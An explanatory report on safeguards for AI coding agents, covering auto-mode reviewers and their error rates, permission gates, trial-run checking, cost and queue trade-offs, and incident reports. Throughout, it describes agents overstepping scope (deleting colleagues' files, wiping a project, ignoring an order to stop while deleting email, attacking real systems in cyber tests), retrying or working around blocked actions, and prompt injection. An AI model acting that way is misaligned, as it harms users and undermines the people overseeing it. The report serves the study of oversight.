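Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and resumes once the user approves a prompt. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that limit. Under the November documentation, the agent in such a run keeps working without carrying out the blocked action.

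This change makes the limit a weaker defence against an agent that keeps trying. If every new attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance of at least one success would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. The true risk should be lower, because a reviewer that has recognised a danger once will probably recognise it again. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews.

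### The March 2026 results

In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the full process had a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. On a separate set of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, it missed 5.7%.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. A reviewer might also find those unnoticed cases harder.

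The number of mistakes these rates produce depends on how often agents propose something dangerous. The table assumes three frequencies for 10,000 calls, none of them measured.

| Assumed share of dangerous calls | Dangerous calls | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 |

When 1 in 1,000 calls is dangerous, about five in six blocks are mistakes. The number of false alarms hardly changes between the rows, because almost all the calls are safe in every row. The number of misses rises in proportion to the share of calls that are dangerous, so the same reviewer lets through far more dangerous calls when an agent is careless.

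A count of blocks is weak evidence that a reviewer works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if every block was a mistake.

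Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

### Later evidence from the vendors

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

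The published figures don't include how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged, and those numbers could change the result. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, harm would have been found in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The systems might flag auto mode sessions more often because agents work for longer in them. They might also flag them less often, so the true comparison could favour auto mode by more than the published one does.

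Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, measured the fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks. It inserted these attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These results are more convincing than the overall figure, which includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, because they suggest that the reviewer had not just learned to recognise particular examples.

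In Trajectory Labs' test of prompt injection, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because the attacks almost never succeeded without it either. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19% to 5.83% when Codex used its sandbox and reviewer together.

OpenAI evaluated its own reviewer in the post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, which the researchers used because OpenAI's ordinary work contains few dangerous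 actions to test on. They also found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### Three reviewers on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have focused on ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files, and paired each with an exact list of what the agent could touch. Some requests named a single target, while others were as vague as a remark that some stale items "could use attention". In April 2026, they reported that auto mode had let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the list.

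One cause was that edits in the project folder were exempt from review. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the usual command for deleting something was missing, the agent edited the records instead. A project without such records wouldn't have this gap. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions that did reach it, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

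In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code and recorded every action that reached each product's reviewer.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
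| Authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers could hardly tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex and Qwen Code even blocked a slightly larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

The percentages don't rank the products fairly, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions and the agents behaved differently. The researchers also had Codex's reviewer check commands that change something inside the sandbox, which normally run without review. Claude Code's 54% comes from only 24 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 72%. When the researchers had its reviewer judge the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

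In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files along with the user's own, and the reviewer approves. The answer key counts this as a mistake because only the user's own files were in scope, but the request didn't include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

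A stronger model can't infer a rule that nobody has stated. When Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to stronger models from the same companies, Codex's misses rose from 77 of 84 to 82, and Qwen Code's from 25 of 35 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to carry out the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

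### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. For the experiment files, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only those that were in the development environment and belonged to both the user and one part of the project. The reviewers then judged the same recorded actions again.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
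|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the added sentence distinguished actions that had looked the same. Codex's range covers two runs, and the fall in its false blocks could be due to chance.

Some misses remained because the reviewer couldn't connect the rule to the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier tool call. The researchers tested this with nine models under a common procedure. When the scope was stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations with tool results hidden and 4% with them visible. Hiding tool results protects the reviewer from planted text, but it can also remove the information needed to apply the rule. Without a stated scope, showing the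 results didn't reduce misses overall, because knowing that a colleague owns a file helps only if the reviewer also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Another of its weaknesses is that a low risk rating can outweigh poor authorisation. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible.

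The added sentence had its largest effect on the agents. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 91 tasks ended with changes the user hadn't authorised. The share of tasks that finished in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

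The sentences were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. Real users probably won't do as well. They may forget a restriction or not think of it until something goes wrong, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken statements. Users may also be reluctant to decide in advance, as most of Yan's rule-writers were.

Naming the target is a simpler precaution. When a request named one target, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of tasks, compared with 31% to 75% for the broadest requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a separate test of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, found that unclear instructions mainly led agents to guess rather than ask, and that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Auto mode may make guessing more common, since it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

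In Claude Code, a user can state a limit in the chat, and Anthropic instructs the reviewer to enforce it until the user lifts it. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long session. Writing the limit in CLAUDE.md avoids this. For a limit that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

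Companies can also state general limits more precisely. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested whether 23 models could recognise actions that matched rules such as "permanently deletes data". A one-sentence definition of each rule was not enough, because the models differed on which actions it covered. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised the detection rate for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false alarms for 21. With the examples, Jev 1.14, the model that Beno's product first relied on, caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%.

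Beno works for a company that sells such a reviewer, and language models wrote both the test cases and their labels. But strong models did almost as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, so the gains don't seem to come from matching words.

### How 89% and 54% can both be right

Claude Code's reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands in one experiment and approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in another. The two experiments used different kinds of action.

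| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Why the action was wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | The danger was plain from the command | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | The agent went beyond what the user had asked | 17% |
| 24 actions under ambiguous requests | Usually, it broke a rule nobody had stated | 54% |

A reviewer needs only general knowledge to recognise a clearly dangerous command, but to catch an action that is harmful only because the file belongs to a colleague, it has to know who owns the file and whether the user meant to include it. Real cases of overreach seem to fall between these two, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent rather than overlooking the danger.

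The miss rate in daily use therefore depends on how many of an agent's harmful actions are obvious and how many break unstated rules. If the split were even, these rates would give a combined miss rate of about 33%. The real split is unknown, and the reviewer also changed between the tests.

The 89% also does not show that the reviewer would outperform people on ambiguous requests. The paid testers were working on unfamiliar code, but the person who made an ambiguous request often knows the rule it left out. Nobody has yet tested whether that person would notice an out-of-scope action in an ordinary approval prompt.

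### Judging an action by its effects

Even a perfectly clear request doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project has stored under that name. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe Caper, a system that runs each command on a trial basis before the reviewer decides:

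1. The system saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working. The container has no network connection.
2. It runs the command while recording which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It reduces this record to a short report, including the exact changes to small text files.
4. A reviewer compares the report with the user's request.
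5. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The command runs only once, so an approved action doesn't have to be run again. In one test, a user asked the agent to update a database with a stored command that also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that did the update.

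Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a set of development requests that can easily lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these had a safe version with the same request and command but a tool that does no damage.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
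| Auto mode, with a substitute reviewer | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's reviewer | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest to compare because they share a harness, an agent and a reviewer model. But the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so these aren't the rates for auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

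The improvement came from the report rather than from a more suspicious reviewer. When the same model judged the hidden tools without the report, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Having a model predict the effects reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins because a prediction left it uncertain. When the report gave it the observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm was 7.8%.

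Who reads the report also matters. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, which shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the hidden-tool tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

On SABER, Caper's reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about as long as it took without the report. The trial run added about 0.5 seconds to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With roughly ten decisions per task, the whole procedure adds about 40 seconds. Model use cost about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone, and nearly all of the increase came from the reviewer rather than the report. The agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval, because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

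The researchers ran each system once and corrected SABER's grading rules themselves. Under the original rules, the harm rate was 9.0% with Caper and 16.0% with auto mode, so the correction doesn't explain the gap. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the trial run and designed a tool to behave well during it.

Caper cuts off the container's network because restoring a snapshot can't undo anything that has happened outside the container. If a command would only affect something outside, such as a branch it would delete from a team's shared repository, the report can show only that the command tried to connect. The reviewer still has to decide based on the command and what the user has said.

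## What the limits cost in task success, money and time

Limits on an agent can make some tasks fail because the agent can't take a step it needs. Other tasks succeed but cost more, because the agent uses more computing to find another way. Work also stops whenever an action waits for review. These effects don't rise and fall together, so a limit with little effect on task success, for example, can still add a lot of expense or delay.

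### The same tasks under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured failed tasks and extra computing with Boundary-Bench, a tool they published in August 2026. It adds security restrictions to an existing test for coding agents. They ran 12 pairs of model and harness, such as GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard set of jobs done in a terminal. Each pair tried every task three times under each of three policies:

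1. With no limits, the agent had administrator rights and open internet access, and could change any file.
2. Without administrator rights, the agent ran as an ordinary user, with no other restrictions.
3. Under the strictest policy, the agent also could reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains and the service running its model, and could change files only in its working folders.

The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. A blocked agent saw only an ordinary error message.

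| Model | Success, no limits | Success, no administrator rights | Success, strictest policy | Extra cost, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
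| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |

Every pair succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy than with no limits, but the sizes of the two effects varied. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21.4%.

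Limits can change which model is the better buy. Without them, one run of all 89 tasks cost $45.59 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $46.20 with Grok 4.5. Under the strictest policy, the two models still solved nearly the same share of tasks, but Sol cost $58.88 and Grok cost $123.49.

Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss in task success. It lowered Luna's success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%, and the network and file restrictions then lowered it to 53.9%. Removing administrator rights therefore accounts for 15.3 of the 18 points Luna lost, and for at least two-thirds of the loss for every other pair.

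The order in which the researchers added the restrictions affects this split. Many tasks involve installing software for the whole computer, which requires both administrator rights and permission to change protected folders. Restricting the folders first might therefore have caused much of the same loss.

Seven tasks had no solution within the strictest policy. Six require the agent to write to a protected location, for example by installing a program in a system folder, and the seventh needs a file from a site that isn't on the list. Without these seven, the loss ranges from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The seven tasks count as a loss only if a company wants agents to do that kind of work.

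The researchers all work for Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the tests. They published the software, so others can repeat the work. They give no confidence intervals for the individual pairs and advise against reading small differences as a ranking. Four pairs scored up to two points higher under the strictest policy than under the looser one before it. Extra restrictions are unlikely to have helped them, so differences of that size are probably noise.

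The graders also failed some correct work because the agent had put it in a folder they didn't check. Fixing this would raise average success under the strictest policy by about one point. The study measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how much harm they prevent.

### What blocked agents do

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early was 2.4% with no limits and 2.7% under the strictest policy. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

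To find out what raised the cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks with no limits and 100 times on each under the strictest policy, then read the 200 restricted runs. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of programming tools from source code because the agent couldn't install the ready-made version. On one task, the workarounds succeeded as often as the usual method but roughly tripled the typical cost. On the other, the cost also tripled, and success fell from 90% to 29%. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

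Agents also made requests that could never succeed. Runs that hit the network limit recorded an average of 10.5 refused connections. Some were automatic, because programs that install software often retry a failed download. But the researchers found no repeated attempts after errors that looked final, such as a message that a folder was read-only. A clearer refusal from the network might therefore save money, and so might telling the agent about the limits at the start, but the study tested neither.

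Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task, and the effects of the strictest policy were fairly predictable from whether that solution still worked. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the average cost was 1.14 times as high. On the 32 tasks where the reference solution broke but another solution existed, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the cost was 2.59 times as high. A company could probably estimate the effects on its own work roughly by running its usual procedures under a proposed policy before giving any tasks to an agent.

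The estimate would apply only to one combination of model and harness. When the researchers moved Grok 4.5 from its own harness, Grok Build, to Codex, its loss under the strictest policy roughly doubled to 13.9 points, while its extra cost fell to 98%.

### The computing cost of other defences

Earlier studies measured the drawbacks of a single policy. The best known concerns CaMeL, a 2025 research system designed to resist prompt injection. In CaMeL, a model writes a program to carry out the user's request. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a security policy before the agent uses it. Davidovich and colleagues cite the 2025 result, in which CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and its task completion rate was several percentage points lower.

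Later tests found larger drawbacks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small, in November 2026. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, 3.3 times the unprotected agent's 28,000, and completed only 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4%. Small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, and each attempt to fix them used more tokens. But only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, compared with 2,322 on the unprotected agent.

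The overhead in time can be even larger. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds per task on 200 tasks with a larger model, Qwen3-max, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent. Both papers present a rival to CaMeL, so their authors had a reason to choose comparisons that favour their own systems.

A defence can also save computing but fail at most tasks. CapLite, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent, and no attack succeeded against it in the same test. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, partly because it fixes its list of changes before reading anything and can't add one that turns out to be necessary.

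Automated reviewers also use computing power. Anthropic says Claude Code's reviewer adds a small number of tokens per tool call. In August 2026 it stopped charging subscribers on most plans for these tokens, so the company bears that cost instead.

### Review as a queue

Waiting for a person is different from the other costs because it can grow suddenly. When requests arrive faster than a reviewer can answer them, they form a queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the mean time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's decision is

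*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the service rate, meaning the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour, and *λ* is the number that arrive in an hour. For a reviewer who can handle 60 an hour, or one a minute, the formula gives these times:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
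| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | 100% | No stable value, because the queue keeps growing |

At 57 requests an hour, the average delay is 1/(60 − 57) of an hour, or 20 minutes. The reviewer still spends only one minute on the average request, and the other 19 minutes are waiting. Increasing requests from 48 to 57 an hour, a rise of less than a fifth, makes the delay four times as long.

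The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, and that one reviewer answers them in order without breaks. It also assumes a particular spread of review times, with many short reviews and a few long ones. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that allows any spread. There, the wait before review begins is proportional to (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. In the simple model *c* is 1, and the wait at 48 requests an hour is 4 minutes. If *c* were 2, because a few requests took much longer than the rest, the wait would be 10 minutes with the same average workload.

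The formula also assumes that new requests keep arriving however long the queue is, but an agent that is waiting for approval usually can't send another request. With a fixed number of agents, the queue therefore can't grow forever, but agents sit idle while they wait. Suppose ten agents each work for five minutes between requests, and one reviewer handles one request a minute. The reviewer needs at least ten minutes to answer all ten agents once, so each agent spends at least half its time waiting.

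### Fewer, batched or faster reviews

A company with an overloaded reviewer can add a second one. If two people shared the 57 requests an hour, the mean time to a decision would fall from 20 minutes to about 1.3. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, lists alternatives for a queue that has reached capacity: send fewer requests to people, block a whole class of actions, or refuse requests by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the option of pausing low-priority agents. Each alternative reduces the reviewer's load, but either the agents do less work or people check fewer of their actions.

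Near capacity, reducing the number of prompts has a large effect: cutting arrivals from 57 an hour to 48 reduces the mean time from 20 minutes to 5. This holds only if the remaining requests take no longer to review, but the easiest ones are usually removed first. In Yan's experiment, people who approved all 18 actions took 142.1 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds each. People who saw only the 10 actions a model had referred to them took 120.0 seconds, or 12 each, so total time fell by only 16% with 44% fewer prompts.

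The rules that users wrote themselves weakened protection but cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The adjusted time saving was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6. At 8 seconds per prompt, the saving should have been nearly a minute. Writing the rules probably took up much of the difference. Yan expects the savings to accumulate over more days, since users write the rules only once.

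Batching means holding requests until the reviewer can examine several together. This can save reading time if the requests belong to the same piece of work. Suppose ten requests take five minutes to review as a batch, instead of ten minutes separately. At 57 requests an hour, the mean time falls from 20 minutes to at most about 14, including the wait for the batch to fill. At 48 an hour, it rises from 5 minutes to more than 10, because requests wait longer for the batch to fill than they did in the old queue. Batching is therefore useful mainly when reviewers are close to their limit. It also requires agents that can keep working while they wait, so it often means reviewing a plan or a finished change instead of single commands.

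Faster, shallower review is the most tempting option. A reviewer who spent 45 seconds on each request instead of 60 could handle 80 an hour, and at 57 arrivals an hour the mean time from request to decision would fall from 20 minutes to 2.6. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost will check less as the queue grows, because every minute spent on one request delays all the others.

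Their model also includes the mistakes that shallow review lets through, which may create extra work for the same reviewer. In the example above, suppose hurried checks miss mistakes in 3% of requests that careful checks would have caught, and each takes ten minutes to fix. This adds an average of 18 seconds per request, bringing the total to 63 seconds, more than the careful review took. At 57 requests an hour, the reviewer has almost no time left. The calculation leaves out any harm that nobody can fix.

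### Do fewer interruptions mean more work done?

Anthropic reports that, at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. A companion article, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

The 25% figure comes from the vendor, and users were not randomly assigned to auto mode. People who already produce more code, or whose work is easier to hand over, may be more likely to choose it. The article also doesn't compare the extra pull requests with the others in size or usefulness. The ninefold figure is for how long the agent runs, which is an even less direct measure of useful work.

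The customers' accounts suggest where gains might come from. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A permission prompt soon after it started could have left it idle all night. The engineer turns auto mode off when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, and he reads each review before it goes out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts show what is possible but not how common it is.

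### The queue moves to code review

If agents finish more changes, somebody has to review the additional work. Boonstra (2026) wrote in April that the bottleneck for her team at Google Cloud had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports the same concern among engineering managers. He hears of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while colleagues who still review carefully feel overloaded.

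The most detailed figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
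|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. In the simple queue model, a reviewer who had been busy half the time would then have no spare capacity. The company coped mostly by moving review to automated tools, and much of the remaining human review became approval without comment.

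He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. In public projects on GitHub, however, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month it examined, but were less likely to receive any review. Neither study assigned work to agents or people at random, so differences in the kind of change may explain part of either result.

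Code quality at the company did not obviously fall because of thinner review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and much of its code was new, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

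## How limits failed in real incidents

Limits on agents have failed in ordinary coding sessions and inside the companies that build the models. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no known damage.

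The researchers attributed each report to the model, the harness, the user's review of requests, or a combination of these.

| Cause | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), failure to follow an explicit instruction (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguard (147), policy too rigid for the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompt (31) |

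The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 causes per report, so harm often required more than one failure. In one report, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. A mistake like that causes damage only if the harness carries out the command and nobody stops it.

In most of the reports that involved user review, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the researchers link to approval fatigue. In the 31 reports with an uninformative prompt, the user saw a command but couldn't tell what it would do to their files.

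Users could not recover some or all of what they lost in 40% of the cases where the outcome is known, and they could recover it easily in 31%.

### What a collection of reports can't show

These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. For example, 97 of the reports concern Claude Code and 37 concern Cursor, another coding agent. If Claude Code had three times as many users as Cursor, and users of both were equally likely to report a problem, its rate of problems per user would be slightly lower than Cursor's.

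The reports also can't show how well approval prompts work. People rarely file a report when a prompt helps them stop a bad command, so the collection mostly contains failures of user review. The 80 reports that involve automatic approval don't show how much riskier it is, because the number of sessions that used it is unknown.

Users are more likely to report severe harm, since someone who loses a whole drive has more reason to write about it than someone who loses a draft. In the reports that indicate when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, but people can't report harm they never discover. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where software developers file bugs, so accidents with non-developers' email or bank accounts are largely missing.

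The collection is more useful as evidence of how limits fail. Sometimes there is no limit, or the limit is too broad or has a gap. In other cases, the limit depends on consent or judgment, and the agent assumes consent it doesn't have or a reviewer dismisses a real warning.

### An instruction with no limit behind it

Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent had access to her real inbox. It began deleting messages without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

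The software didn't make the agent wait for the user's answer before deleting anything, and it didn't enforce her order to stop. In 28 of the 290 reports, the harness had dropped an instruction while shortening a long session, which a better model couldn't have prevented by itself.

Yan responded to this kind of failure by building a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies the user's rules to each call. To apply a rule about deletion, the proxy has to identify which tools delete things. Its labels for the main action of 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, matched human judgment 90% of the time. When a label has low confidence, the proxy asks the user, but a wrong label with high confidence could still let a deletion through.

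### A grant broader than the task

In one of the 290 reports, a Cursor user wanted an agent to clean up duplicate files. Cursor's delete protection blocked this, so the user turned it off. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The user needed the agent to delete some duplicates, but turning off the protection let the agent delete anything in the project. The setting could not allow only the deletions the task required. The researchers found the same problem with sandboxes, which sometimes blocked legitimate tests and builds until users disabled them.

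The YoloFS file system makes a broad grant of access less dangerous by holding all of an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. In the Cursor case, YoloFS would have kept the original files until the user had seen the list of deletions. It can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, so it asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

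The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from users. The user's final check still matters, because agents often failed to undo the damage in the later test by Wu, Chen and colleagues.

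### A wrongly configured boundary

Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In each test, Anthropic asked the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

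The prompts also did not limit where the models could look, so the models had permission to attack, and only the network boundary kept the attack away from real targets. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
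| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
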